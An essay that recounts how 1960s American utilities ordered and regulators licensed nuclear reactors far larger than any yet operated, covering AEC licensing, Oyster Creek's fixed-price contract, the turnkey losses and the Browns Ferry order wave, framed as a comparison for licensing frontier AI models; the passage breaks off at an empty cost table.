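# The 1960s scale-up of commercial reactors beyond operating experience, and what it implies for licensing frontier AI models

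## How American reactors were built and licensed before 1963

Between 1963 and 1969, American utilities ordered reactors of 500 to 1,100 megawatts, and the federal government licensed them, although operating experience extended only to reactors of about 200 megawatts. Reactors take years to build, so utilities ordered large units well before there was any evidence of how they behaved. Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt plant in New Jersey ordered in 1963, entered commercial service only in 1969. Governments now face a related question about frontier AI models, the most capable general systems of their day, which developers train at scales nobody has tried before.

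The reactor designers and regulators of the 1960s inherited their technology, a little experience and a licensing procedure from the 1950s. Their later decisions are hard to understand without knowing about all three.

### How a light-water reactor works

A nuclear power plant is a steam plant that gets its heat from splitting atoms. In the reactor's core, neutrons split atoms of uranium-235. Each split (fission) releases heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes, usually made of zirconium. Water flows past the tubes, carries off the heat and slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission. A reactor that uses ordinary water for both purposes is called a light-water reactor; rival designs of the 1950s used heavy water, helium gas or liquid sodium. Operators or automatic controls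 stop the chain reaction by pushing rods of a neutron-absorbing material, such as boron, into the core.

Two versions of the light-water reactor won the American market. Westinghouse developed the pressurized-water reactor for the submarine *Nautilus*. High pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and that water heats a second loop, where steam forms and drives the turbine. General Electric's boiling-water reactor has only one loop. The water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine, which saves the cost of a steam generator.

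Engineers rate a nuclear plant by the electricity it delivers, in electrical megawatts (MWe), and by the heat its core produces, in thermal megawatts (MWt). The thermal figure is about three times the electrical one because most of the heat leaves the plant as waste. Utilities bought plants for their electrical output, but the thermal figure matters more for safety because it measures the heat that the cooling system has to remove.

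Some of that heat persists after shutdown because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and warm the fuel as they decay. This decay heat is highest at the moment of shutdown, when Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, the main history of reactor regulation in these years, puts it at about 7 percent of the earlier level. The percentage is much the same for small and large cores, so a larger core produces more decay heat. A 200 MWe plant has a core of roughly 600 MWt and produces about 42 MWt of decay heat at shutdown. A 1,000 MWe plant produces about 210 MWt, more than the full electrical output of any but the largest plant running in 1963. If the cooling water escapes through a broken pipe (a loss-of-coolant accident), decay heat alone can damage the core and perhaps melt it.

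Three barriers separate the radioactive material in the core from the people outside. The first is the fuel pellets and the metal tubes around them, called cladding, which hold much of the material in place. The second is the pressure vessel, a huge steel container that, with its pipes and pumps, encloses the cooling water. The third is the containment, a sealed steel or concrete structure as much as twenty stories high. In the early 1960s, reviewers still counted on the containment to hold if the other barriers failed, and they came to doubt it only later, when cores grew larger. The barriers are not fully independent, because a large pipe break opens the second and, by draining the cooling water, threatens the first.

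Early reviewers also relied on distance for protection, and preferred remote sites where an accident would reach few people. A utility that wanted to build closer to its customers had to offer engineered safeguards instead, which were built-in equipment such as core sprays, filters and emergency water injection.

### The plants running by 1963

| Plant | Type | Size (MWe) | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
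| Shippingport, Pennsylvania | pressurized water | 60 | 1957 |
| Dresden 1, Illinois | boiling water | 180 | completed 1959 |
| Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | pressurized water | 140 | August 1960; full power June 1961 |
| Indian Point 1, New York | pressurized water | 265 | 1962 |
| Hallam, Nebraska | sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | 75 | first chain reaction 1962 |
| Humboldt Bay, California | boiling water | about 48 | 1963 |

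Sources disagree on some of these ratings. Walker gives 180 MWe for Dresden and 140 for Yankee Rowe. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, list 200 and 175 MWe for the single units that entered service in 1960 and 1961, perhaps because they drew on a 1976 federal status list that recorded later ratings. The 265 MWe for Indian Point comes from their 1962 entry, which is also a single unit. Excluding the government-owned Shippingport, they count five commercial units in the country at the end of 1963, with a combined capacity of 780 MWe, which is less than that of single reactors utilities would soon order.

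Many early plants were built to find out which reactor design worked. In January 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of nuclear energy, opened a demonstration programme that offered private builders research help and seven years of free use of government-owned fuel. A second round, aimed at small utilities, limited reactors to between 5 and 40 MWe. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's history of regulation up to 1962, describes varied proposals, including an organic-cooled reactor at Piqua, Ohio, a 17 MWe heavy-water reactor at Parr, South Carolina, and a gas-cooled reactor at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. By the time the programme ended in 1963, light-water reactors had come out ahead of the other designs.

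Early experience with commercial reactors was good but brief. Yankee Rowe cost 20 percent less than its builders had estimated, and the first reactors had minor troubles but no major accident. But at the start of 1963, Dresden had been complete for little more than three years and Yankee Rowe had been at full power for eighteen months. Engineers could learn something from this record about pumps, fuel and operating routine, but almost nothing about severe accidents, because none had happened.

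Test reactors provided some of the missing evidence. Argonne National Laboratory ran a series of small boiling reactors called BORAX at a government station in Idaho from 1953. Its engineers ended their tests of the first one with an extreme power surge that melted part of the core, and they confirmed that steam forming in the water damps the reaction by itself. The tests provided evidence about runaway power but little about what happens to a core after it loses its water.

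### The AEC and its overseers

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly and left the agency to keep producing weapons, promote a private nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards. The motive was only partly energy, and Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, stress Washington's fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian reactors and the prestige that came with it.

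Members of Congress had considered separate agencies for promotion and regulation, but decided against it because there were too few nuclear engineers to staff both and because the two might work at cross-purposes while the technology was so young. These were respectable reasons, but the decision left regulation to an agency that also wanted the industry to grow. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that the benefits of the atom would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1964 the regulatory staff made up 339 of the agency's roughly 7,000 people, and Walker reports that staff in other offices thought of it as something of a backwater.

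Congress also pressed the AEC to move faster. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, was the only committee that oversaw the AEC, so the agency could not appeal to a friendlier one. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee's leading members cared about safety, but they usually complained that the AEC was too slow. In 1956 two of them, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the government itself build six nuclear plants of different designs. The bill failed narrowly in the House, but it made the AEC feel a greater need to show results.

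The main counterweight was the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time experts, mostly from universities and national laboratories. It grew out of a committee the AEC set up in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. For each proposed reactor, Teller's group asked the designers to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of something worse. If they succeeded, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. Teller argued that industries normally learn by trial and error, but that this was intolerable where one error could endanger a city, so the trials had to take place on paper. The first engineer on the committee told Teller that safeguards should instead rest on actual experience, of which there was hardly any. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

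Nobody resolved that disagreement. Almost every application brought a new design, so the AEC could not write general standards, and its staff and the ACRS judged each reactor individually. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the ACRS, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that with so many technical uncertainties and so little operating experience, "the determination that the hazard is acceptably low is a matter of competent ..." The following year he published some of these uncertainties, including how steel behaves under stress in a reactor, how radiation alters materials, how water reacts with zirconium and uranium, and how to clean up a large area after an accident.

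McCullough deserves credit for his candour, though an honest reviewer could hardly have said anything else. But a standard of competent judgment depends heavily on who the judges are and how independent they are. From late summer 1956 to mid-1957, McCullough held a senior post on the AEC's own hazards staff while still chairing the outside committee that was supposed to give a second opinion, and some of the committee's members were uneasy about his holding both roles.

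### A licence in two steps

The 1954 Act divided licensing into two stages, a pattern Congress took from the Communications Act of 1934. The owner first needed a construction permit and then, once the plant was built, an operating licence before loading fuel.

By the early 1960s a utility usually began with informal talks with the AEC staff about a site. It then filed an application built around a "preliminary hazards summary report", which described the site, the design, the safety systems and possible accidents. The staff reviewed this, typically found gaps, and met with the utility and the manufacturer to resolve them. The ACRS reviewed the same application separately, concentrating on its novel features, and sent the AEC chairman a letter that often named problems to solve before operation. After a public hearing, the AEC could issue a construction permit. When construction was well along,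 the utility submitted a final report with the completed design, which the staff and the ACRS also reviewed. Even then the AEC often granted only a provisional licence of up to eighteen months and limited the reactor's power while it monitored performance.

At the first step the applicant had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". An applicant could meet this standard before the reactor's specific design was settled. The AEC's findings for the Piqua reactor, now on file at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its successor as regulator, give reasonable assurance about a reactor "of the general type planned" at that site. An applicant could leave out technical data as long as the AEC had reasonable assurance that they would follow. Detailed designs of safety systems and the results of unfinished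 research could also come later.

Officials knew this approach was open to criticism. Walker and Wellock write that officials accepted it because they saw no other way to develop reactors quickly. The difficulty was partly circular, because useful safety codes required standard designs, which required experience, which required plants. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that the agency would probably have to issue conditional permits for all the demonstration reactors for the next few years. He and his colleagues expected research to settle the open questions during construction. They also reasoned that an owner with money in an unfinished plant had a strong incentive to help.

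That last argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because a regulator has strong reason to sympathize with an owner who has a finished plant and an unanswered safety question, especially if the regulator's other task is to help the industry succeed.

The issue reached the courts through a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. In January 1956 a group of utilities, the Power Reactor Development Company, applied to build a fast breeder, a design that makes new fuel as it runs and was far less familiar than a light-water plant. The ACRS had reservations, but the AEC, which then treated ACRS reports as internal papers, granted a construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring the AEC to publish the committee's advice on every plant and hold a public hearing on every construction permit.

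Labour unions challenged the permit, and in *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States* (1960) the D.C. Circuit held that the AEC had to make its full safety finding when it authorized construction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to operate it, and despite the worry about money already spent on construction, the Court declined to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers when the company applied to operate. Justice William Douglas, dissenting with Justice Hugo Black, argued that the statute required a safety finding for a licence, treated a construction permit as a licence, and set no lower standard for permits. The majority's reading was more practical, since requiring a full finding at the first step would have stopped most of the demonstration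 programme.

Under the 1954 Act, the AEC could issue a commercial licence only after finding that a type of reactor had "practical value", and it held that it could not make that finding without long operating experience. In the meantime, it licensed power reactors under a section meant for research and development, which directed it to impose the minimum regulation consistent with public safety. It therefore issued permits for the large plants of the 1960s as research facilities, even though utilities were buying them as proven commercial machines.

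## Oyster Creek and the fixed-price contracts of 1963 to 1966

By 1962 the demonstration plants had shown that light-water reactors worked, but their electricity cost more than electricity from coal. Nuclear plants cost more to build than coal plants but less to fuel, and the small plants of the 1950s cost so much per kilowatt of output that the fuel savings could not make up the difference. The industry expected the cost per kilowatt to fall sharply in plants of 200 to 400 MWe or more. But utilities would not risk financing the first of these larger plants, the AEC showed no interest in subsidizing them and, in Montgomery and Quirk's account, orders stopped.

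The Joint Committee ended the standstill in 1962 by reserving $20 million of the AEC's existing funds for design and research help on commercial-size light-water reactors. Two buyers used the money, both for Westinghouse plants. In December 1962 the Connecticut Yankee Atomic Power Company, a consortium of utilities, ordered a 550 MWe unit for Haddam Neck, Connecticut, which Walker notes was more than twice the size of any reactor then running. A month later Southern California Edison announced San Onofre 1, a 375 MWe unit on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. After the subsidy each plant cost about $180 per kilowatt, against $110 to $160 for a coal plant. Even with cheaper fuel, neither looked likely to produce power for less than the fossil-fuel plants in its region.

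Montgomery and Quirk class both orders as turnkey contracts, in which the manufacturer designed, built, licensed and tested the whole plant before handing it over, so that in theory the utility had only to turn a key. The manufacturer usually fixed the price in advance for everything except interest during construction, so it paid the difference if labour, steel or a new safety requirement cost more than expected. A delay could still cost the utility extra interest on money it had already spent.

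### General Electric's bid

General Electric had no part in these orders. By 1959 it had 14,000 people working on nuclear projects, more than any other American company, but its last reactor order dated from 1961, and public opposition threatened that plant, planned for Bodega Bay in northern California. When Jersey Central Power and Light asked for bids on a large plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, makers of conventional plants competed with General Electric and Westinghouse. *Time* magazine reported that the two reactor companies were "knocking heads" and that the contract was "almost a must" for General Electric.

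General Electric won the Oyster Creek contract with a turnkey offer of $66 million for 515 MWe, without a direct AEC subsidy. According to Walker, the company expected to lose money at that price and hoped to open the market by showing that a nuclear plant could make electricity more cheaply than a conventional one. Montgomery and Quirk, summarizing an earlier study by the analyst Mooz, add that General Electric's engineers hoped to learn fast enough that selling two more plants like it would let the company break even.

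Accounts of Oyster Creek's price and capacity differ. Montgomery and Quirk put the price at $132 per kilowatt, but $66 million divided by 515 MWe gives $128, and $132 fits a rating of 500 MWe. Gordon (2023), in *General Public Utilities Announces Plans for a Commercial Nuclear Reactor*, gives a price of $76.6 million and a capacity that began at 550 MWe and rose to 640. According to *Construction of Oyster Creek Nuclear Reactor*, an engineering article, General Electric guaranteed 540 MWe, measured before the plant's own consumption, and designed the unit to be capable of 670, which helps explain why the ratings differ. The choice of rating changes the price per kilowatt considerably, since $66 million for 640 MWe is only $103 per kilowatt.

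Jersey Central's parent company, General Public Utilities, announced the order on 12 December 1963. Early the next year the utility published the analysis behind its decision. The analysis projected lower annual costs for the nuclear plant than for either a coal plant on the same site or one beside a mine in western Pennsylvania. The magazine Resources, in about 1970, gave the promised lifetime cost as less than 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, told President Johnson that Oyster Creek was an "economic breakthrough".

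The claim that the plant needed no subsidy was true only of direct payments. *Resources* notes that the government still owned the fuel it leased to utilities and set the price of enrichment, and that either arrangement could hide a subsidy.

Comparisons with coal also depended on how steadily a plant would run. Cost studies of the time typically assumed that a nuclear plant would have a capacity factor of 80 percent, meaning that it would produce 80 percent of what it could in a year at constant full power. Construction cost per kilowatt-hour rises as the capacity factor falls. Oyster Creek, at $132 per kilowatt, would have had the same construction cost per kilowatt-hour running at 59 percent as Connecticut Yankee, at $180 per kilowatt, running at 80 percent. Montgomery and Quirk report that some utility managers doubted the 80 percent assumption as early as the mid-1960s, but nobody had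 run a plant this large, so neither side had an operating record to support its view.

### How the manufacturers estimated the cost of a larger plant

The manufacturers estimated the cost of large plants by extrapolating from the expense of building small ones. They had good reason to expect savings. A large plant, like a small one, needs one site and one control room. The steel in a tank or pipe also grows more slowly than the volume it holds, because surface area grows more slowly than volume. Engineers often express this with a simple formula:

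cost of large plant = cost of small plant × (large size ÷ small size)ⁿ

A larger plant costs less per kilowatt if the exponent n is below 1, and the same per kilowatt if n is 1, because total cost then rises in proportion to size. A common rule of thumb for chemical plants is that n is 0.6.

In an invented example, a 100 MWe plant costs $30 million, or $300 per kilowatt. With an exponent of 0.6, a plant five times as large costs 2.63 times as much, or $79 million, which is $158 per kilowatt and about 0.53 times the smaller plant's cost per kilowatt. With an exponent of 0.8, the larger plant costs $109 million, or $217 per kilowatt, 38 percent more than the first forecast. A modest error in the exponent can therefore make a plant that was forecast to be competitive uncompetitive, and a manufacturer whose largest plants deliver about 200 MWe cannot check the exponent at 500 MWe.

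General Electric's own prices give a rough idea of what it may have assumed. Montgomery and Quirk's tables list Dresden 2 in Illinois, a turnkey unit of about 809 MWe ordered in 1965, at an estimated $110 per kilowatt, or $89 million in all, as of January 1967. Compared with Oyster Creek's $66 million for 515 MWe, that implies an exponent of about 0.66. But Millstone 1 in Connecticut, another General Electric turnkey unit larger than Oyster Creek, was listed at $148 per kilowatt in the same month. Bids also depend on the site, the year and the competition, so the match at Dresden could easily be a coincidence.

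The formula works only if the larger plant is essentially an enlarged version of the smaller one, with the same design, safety equipment and construction time. Large reactors did not fully meet any of these conditions. A bigger core needs more equipment to remove its decay heat, and the bigger plants also took longer to finish. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Department of Energy, cites a statistical analysis by the federal Energy Information Administration that separated the effect of size from that of construction time. When the analysts held construction time constant, larger reactors produced cheaper power, so the savings that engineers calculated may well have been real. But larger reactors took so much longer to build that, overall, cost per unit of capacity rose with size.

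No one could have run that analysis in 1963, and the manufacturers did take some precautions. According to Walker, they used stronger construction materials, computer-assisted design and wide margins of error in their calculations. They had also been enlarging coal-fired plants in the same way since the early 1950s, apparently with success.

### Philip Sporn's assessment

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked Philip Sporn for an outside opinion on whether Oyster Creek was the breakthrough that Seaborg described. Sporn was a former president of American Electric Power, one of the country's largest utilities, and in 1949 he had chaired a committee on cooperation between the power industry and the AEC. The Joint Committee published his evaluation, with comments from the AEC and industry, in *Nuclear Power Economics, Analysis and Comments, 1964* (1964).

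According to Walker's summary, Sporn concluded that Oyster Creek was not a major breakthrough. He thought the forecast of the plant's lifetime costs was too optimistic, and he attributed the low bid partly to unusually fierce competition between two manufacturers, which other buyers could not count on. He pointed out that General Electric had based its price on extrapolation and had no experience building such a plant. In August 1964 he told the trade magazine *Electrical World* that competition might lead a manufacturer to accept more uncertainty in its turnkey price "than might be tolerable repeatedly".

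Sporn's objection was sound whether or not he knew what the plant would really cost. A fixed price shows what a seller will accept on one occasion, and it is weak evidence of cost when the seller badly wants the order and has never built the product.

Most utilities were cautious at first. They announced only two nuclear units in 1964 and six in 1965, by Montgomery and Quirk's count. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, a popular history, some utilities asked for reactor prices merely to bargain with their coal suppliers. Coal companies cut their prices in several cases, which put more pressure on the reactor manufacturers to keep theirs low.

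### What the contracts cost the manufacturers

General Electric, Westinghouse and some smaller firms offered turnkey plants at or near Oyster Creek's price for two and a half years after that contract. In June 1966 General Electric announced that it would stop selling complete plants at a fixed price in the United States. Westinghouse stopped at about the same time but did not formally announce it until 1971.

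The number of these plants is uncertain. Montgomery and Quirk count thirteen contracts from December 1962 onward, Walker counts twelve sales in the three years after Oyster Creek, and Gillespie and colleagues count fourteen. A federal list has twenty-five, mainly because it includes small development reactors from before 1962. The lists also differ on individual large plants, such as Connecticut Yankee and Indian Point 2.

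Oyster Creek went badly for General Electric. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, the company received a construction permit for its customer on 15 December 1964, within about a year of the announcement. *Resources* then mentions cracks in the pressure vessel's welds and a delay of more than two years. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1968) did not finish its review for the operating licence until December 1968, after eight subcommittee meetings and four full committee meetings. The utility reported a cost of about $90 million, well above the contract price, perhaps because the fixed price left out interest and some of the utility's own expenses.

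Montgomery and Quirk estimate the manufacturers' losses by comparing the costs that utilities reported with the construction costs calculated from an engineering model prepared for the AEC in 1974. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Manufacturer and plant | Reported by utility | Modelled cost | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General Electric** | | | |
| Oyster Creek | 91 | 170 | 79 |
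| Dresden 2 and 3 | 230 | 413 | 183 |
| Millstone 1 | 97 | 182 | 85 |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | 250 | 448 | 198 |
| Monticello | 105 | 168 | 63 |
| **Westinghouse** | | | |
| San Onofre 1 | 97 | 131 | 34 |
| Connecticut Yankee | 92 | 149 | 57 |
| Ginna | 83 | 161 | 78 |
| Robinson 2 | 78 | 179 | 101 |
| Point Beach 1 and 2 | 128 | 329 | 201 |
| **Total** | **1,251** | **2,330** | **1,079** |

The total, about $1.08 billion, agrees with the combined losses of around $1 billion that Mooz reported, citing letters from executives of the two companies. Montgomery and Quirk nevertheless call the estimates "at best, educated guesses", because the firm that built the model had a poor record of predicting costs. Walker says only that the losses ran into the "hundreds of millions of dollars".

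The table may overstate the losses. A Westinghouse executive told Mooz that San Onofre had come in under budget and made a good profit, and that Connecticut Yankee had made a modest one. The model shows a combined loss of $91 million on the same two plants. If the executive was right, the model overstated the cost of San Onofre by at least $34 million, or 26 percent of the modelled figure, and that of Connecticut Yankee by at least $57 million, or 38 percent. Cutting every modelled cost by 26 to 38 percent would reduce the total loss to between $200 million and $470 million, which fits Walker's phrase. This adjustment is crude, because these were the two earliest plants and Westinghouse may have finished most of the work on them before wages rose, so the model could have been more accurate for the later ones. But the losses were large under either estimate.

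The fixed-price contracts also make it harder to claim that reactors of this period were cheap to build. In the blog post *where did the turnkey contracts go*, Devanney uses a later compilation of construction costs to report that only one turnkey plant cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money. If the compilation records what utilities paid, the plants look cheap partly because General Electric and Westinghouse covered some of the cost.

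### Loss leader or demonstration

Montgomery and Quirk set out two explanations of the turnkey contracts. In one, which they take from Mooz, the contracts were loss leaders, sold below cost to bring in customers. General Electric offered a price it knew to be too low, and Westinghouse had to follow. Both companies stopped offering the contracts when they saw what the plants would really cost, but by then utilities believed the low figures and kept ordering without a guaranteed price. Those plants came into service six to eight years later at two to three times the turnkey price. AIER (2026), a report from the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, still gives much the same account, in which the guarantees set off a rush of orders and the losses then shifted the risk to plant owners.

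Montgomery and Quirk prefer a different explanation, which they also develop with Burness in *The Turnkey Era in Nuclear Power* (1980). They distinguish the risk that large reactors would not work from the risk that they would cost too much. Manufacturers had the most to gain from proving that large reactors worked, so it made sense for them to pay for what were in effect private demonstration projects. Utilities were better placed to carry the risk of high costs because, as regulated monopolies, they could recover those costs from their customers. A manufacturer that kept guaranteeing prices would have had to charge extra for the insurance. It would also have had an incentive to fit cheap components that were expensive to run, since it guaranteed only the construction cost. On this account, the end of turnkey contracts was a return to normal practice once utilities trusted the technology.

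The best evidence for the second explanation is that the causes Westinghouse gave for its overruns became serious after the manufacturers had withdrawn their offers. Westinghouse blamed labour costs, which it said had risen by about 5 percent a year before 1967 and 30 percent a year afterwards, as well as falling productivity, the environmental movement and higher licensing costs. If these were the causes, the manufacturers' reason for withdrawing cannot have been that they foresaw the overruns. Montgomery and Quirk find no sign that the manufacturers knew more about these trends than the utilities did.

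Westinghouse, however, had an interest in blaming events outside its control. Rising wages cannot account for the whole gap at Oyster Creek, because General Electric expected a loss when it signed the contract. Later inflation probably made that loss much bigger.

The prices utilities expected to pay support the loss-leader account more directly. In January 1967, the estimated cost of plants ordered in 1966 on ordinary contracts averaged $122 per kilowatt, slightly less than the $126 for turnkey plants ordered that year. Buyers without a price guarantee were therefore still planning to pay about the turnkey price. Montgomery and Quirk say that estimates in 1966 and 1967 seem to have been based on turnkey quotations, and Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the low prices led many utilities to underestimate their costs.

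It is harder to show that the manufacturers deceived anyone. Sporn had given his warning publicly in 1964. General Electric acknowledged in its annual report, issued in 1967, that "earlier commitments made to win customer acceptance" of the technology were still affecting its earnings, and the president of the National Coal Association promptly used the remark to argue that reactor prices were unreliable. Utilities could have drawn the same conclusion, but they could pass much of an overrun on to their customers, and under the usual rules a more expensive plant also raised the profit that regulators allowed them. The arrangement that Montgomery and Quirk regard as a sensible way to allocate the risk therefore also weakened the utilities' incentive to check the price.

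The demonstration account also has a problem with dates. A demonstration is useful to later buyers once it has produced results, but none of the large turnkey plants was in commercial service in June 1966, when General Electric withdrew its offer. San Onofre did not reach full power until December 1967, and Oyster Creek entered service two years after that. Montgomery and Quirk say that reports of progress in building San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee reassured the utilities. Those reports could show that Westinghouse was able to build a large reactor, but utilities took back the cost risk before anyone knew how reliably such a reactor would run.

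## Browns Ferry and the rush of orders from 1966 to 1968

In June 1966, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, announced that it had ordered two 1,065 MWe reactors from General Electric for Browns Ferry, Alabama. General Electric stopped offering complete plants at a fixed price that month.

TVA was a surprising customer because manufacturers had expected large reactors to compete first in the Northeast and California, where fuel was expensive. TVA operated close to major coalfields and paid well below the national average for fuel. Resources magazine reported that TVA made about 75 percent of its electricity from coal in 1965. "An Atomic Bomb in the Land of Coal", an article in *Fortune*, said that the two fuels had competed "on equal terms" and that atomic energy had won decisively. Walker writes that many utility analysts took the order as conclusive evidence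 that nuclear power had come of age.

The terms were less equal than *Fortune* suggested. TVA knew from long experience what coal plants cost, whereas General Electric had calculated the economies of its reactors from much smaller units. As of January 1967, the construction estimate was $116 per kilowatt, or about $124 million for each unit. TVA had no fixed price for construction, so it carried the risk of an overrun. Montgomery and Quirk report that General Electric did guarantee fuel prices at certain plants, including Browns Ferry, for up to twelve years of operation.

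Each Browns Ferry unit was to be four times the size of Indian Point 1, the largest commercial reactor then running. A single unit would also exceed the entire country's commercial nuclear capacity, which Montgomery and Quirk put at 992 MWe in ten units at the end of 1966 and 1,004 MWe at the end of 1967. The margin is narrow and ratings vary, but Walker's lower ratings for Dresden 1 and Yankee Rowe would widen it by 55 MWe.

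### The orders and the gap in experience

By the end of September 1966, utilities had announced more than 17,000 MWe of new nuclear capacity, three times the total for all of 1965. Philip Sporn later called the surge the "great bandwagon market". The table gives Walker's count of reactor orders by manufacturer, with the nuclear share of all generating capacity that utilities ordered each year.

| Year | General Electric | Westinghouse | Babcock and Wilcox | Combustion Engineering | Total | Nuclear share |
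|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7* | 17% |
| 1966 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 47% |

*Includes a gas-cooled reactor from General Atomics for Fort St. Vrain, Colorado.

Other counts differ slightly. The main table in Montgomery and Quirk lists 21 orders in 1966 and 16 in 1968, while their text mentions 23 announcements in 1966, most of them after June. Orders fell to eight in 1969. Resources gives a nuclear share of 25 percent for 1965 because it counts only steam plants and relies on announcements.

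Construction permits are a better measure of the gap in experience than orders, because each permit required a decision by the government as well as by a buyer. Between the Oyster Creek order in 1963 and the start of that plant's commercial operation in 1969, the AEC issued 38 construction permits for larger plants, 28 of them for plants of 800 to 1,100 MWe. Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre came into service in 1968, so by the end of the period reviewers had a little experience of reactors of around 500 MWe but none of reactors of 800 MWe or more. Dresden 2, at about 809 MWe, came on line only in 1970, and the first units above 1,000 MWe followed in 1973.

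Engineers called the practice design by extrapolation, which meant designing a larger unit from smaller ones without waiting for the sizes in between to run. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which usually pressed the AEC to hurry, warned that manufacturers had made a "far greater extrapolation in capacity" than anyone had made in one step with conventional plants. By the late 1960s, experience with conventional plants was no longer very reassuring either. One utility executive said he had hoped his huge new coal units would run like the old ones, but that they did not.

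### Why cautious utilities placed orders

Utility managers were strongly averse to risk, and most had kept away from nuclear power in the 1950s. They changed their minds in large part because they took the prices of turnkey contracts as evidence of what a reactor cost. Confident experts also helped persuade them. In November 1966 *Electrical World* quoted Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as saying that the reactors ordered that year would make electricity for 25 percent less than coal.

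Utilities also needed new plants of some kind because demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year since early in the century, doubling roughly every ten years. Reactors suited the base load, the part of demand that continues day and night, because they cost a lot to build but little to fuel.

Power pools made very large units practical. In a pool, neighbouring utilities connect their systems, share reserves and sometimes invest in plants together. For a utility with 5,000 MWe of demand growing at 7 percent a year, a 1,065 MWe reactor covers almost three years of growth, and much of its capacity would be idle at first. In a pool with 15,000 MWe of demand, the same reactor covers about one year's growth, and the owner can sell the power it does not need. The blackout that struck the Northeast in November 1965 gave utilities another reason to build reserves. Pools also let small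 companies take a share in plants that only the seventy or so largest utilities could have ordered alone.

Coal was becoming less attractive. Coal plants were an obvious target for the campaign against air pollution, which had won federal support in the Clean Air Act of 1963, and utilities began to allow for the cost of cleaning them up. Coal and its transport were slowly becoming more expensive, and Montgomery and Quirk say that by 1966 the cost of building a coal plant was rising by 15 percent or more a year. Nuclear fuel looked likely to get cheaper. After Congress allowed private ownership of reactor fuel in 1964, some buyers negotiated uranium prices as low as $4.50 a pound for delivery after 1970, compared with the government's fixed price of $8. A utility that already burned coal, oil and gas could also treat a reactor as insurance against a shortage of any of them.

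Privately owned utilities had another reason to order reactors, because the profit that state commissions allowed them rose with the capital they invested. At an allowed return of 7 percent, a $150 million reactor would earn $10.5 million a year and a $100 million coal plant $7 million. The larger investment benefits shareholders only if the allowed return exceeds what the utility pays to raise the money. When it does, a high construction cost is partly an attraction. This cannot explain Browns Ferry, because TVA belonged to the government and had no shareholders.

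### Error, subsidy or ordinary choice

Historians and economists disagree about which of these reasons mattered most. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian emphasize mistaken forecasts in their 1978 book *Light Water*. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a pro-nuclear blog post that quotes the book at length, describes failed economic predictions as one of the book's main themes and says Bupp and Derian blamed over-optimism. The blogger thinks much of the optimism was technically justified and faults Bupp and Derian for overlooking how hard the suppliers of older fuels would fight to keep their markets.

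AIER argues that federal research money, regulated profits and a limit on liability encouraged utilities to take risks they would have refused in a free market. The limit came from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which reactor owners bought up to $60 million of private insurance and the government covered the next $500 million of damage from an accident. A government study that year estimated that an accident at a 200 MW reactor could cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress extended the arrangement for ten years in 1966, when utilities were ordering reactors five times as large as the one in the study.

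The liability limit may well have been necessary for the rush, since private insurers would not cover the full risk, but it does not explain the timing well. Orders dried up in 1962 even though Price-Anderson had been law since 1957 and state commissions had regulated utility profits for even longer. Something else must have changed between 1962 and 1966, and the most obvious candidate is the price manufacturers quoted.

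Montgomery and Quirk see the orders as fairly ordinary business decisions. They argue that utilities and manufacturers mostly chose what looked most profitable given the best data they had, and that a reactor could be worth buying even if its power cost slightly more than coal power. They add that the utilities may have been right, given what later happened to coal prices. They calculate that reactors that entered service in 1973 produced electricity in 1974 for 1.46 cents per kilowatt-hour, including construction costs, compared with 1.84 cents for coal plants of the same age. However, those figures cover only a few reactors, and the plants that finished first tended to be the cheapest.

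This is a reasonable defence of an individual utility, but a weaker one of the market as a whole, because "the best data available" consisted largely of price quotations and other utilities' decisions. When TVA chose a reactor, its choice looked like new information to every other buyer, yet TVA had no results from a large reactor either. While the orders were still coming in, Resources called their growth remarkable because they rested on "the calculated expectation, not the accomplished demonstration, of competitiveness". A utility that wanted a demonstration could have built coal plants for a few more years while it waited.

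### What happened to the cost estimates

Utilities revised their cost estimates during construction. The next table, from Montgomery and Quirk, shows the average expected final cost in dollars per kilowatt. The 1966 column excludes turnkey plants, and the 1967 column includes one.

| Date of estimate | Ordered in 1966 | Ordered in 1967 |
|---|---|---|
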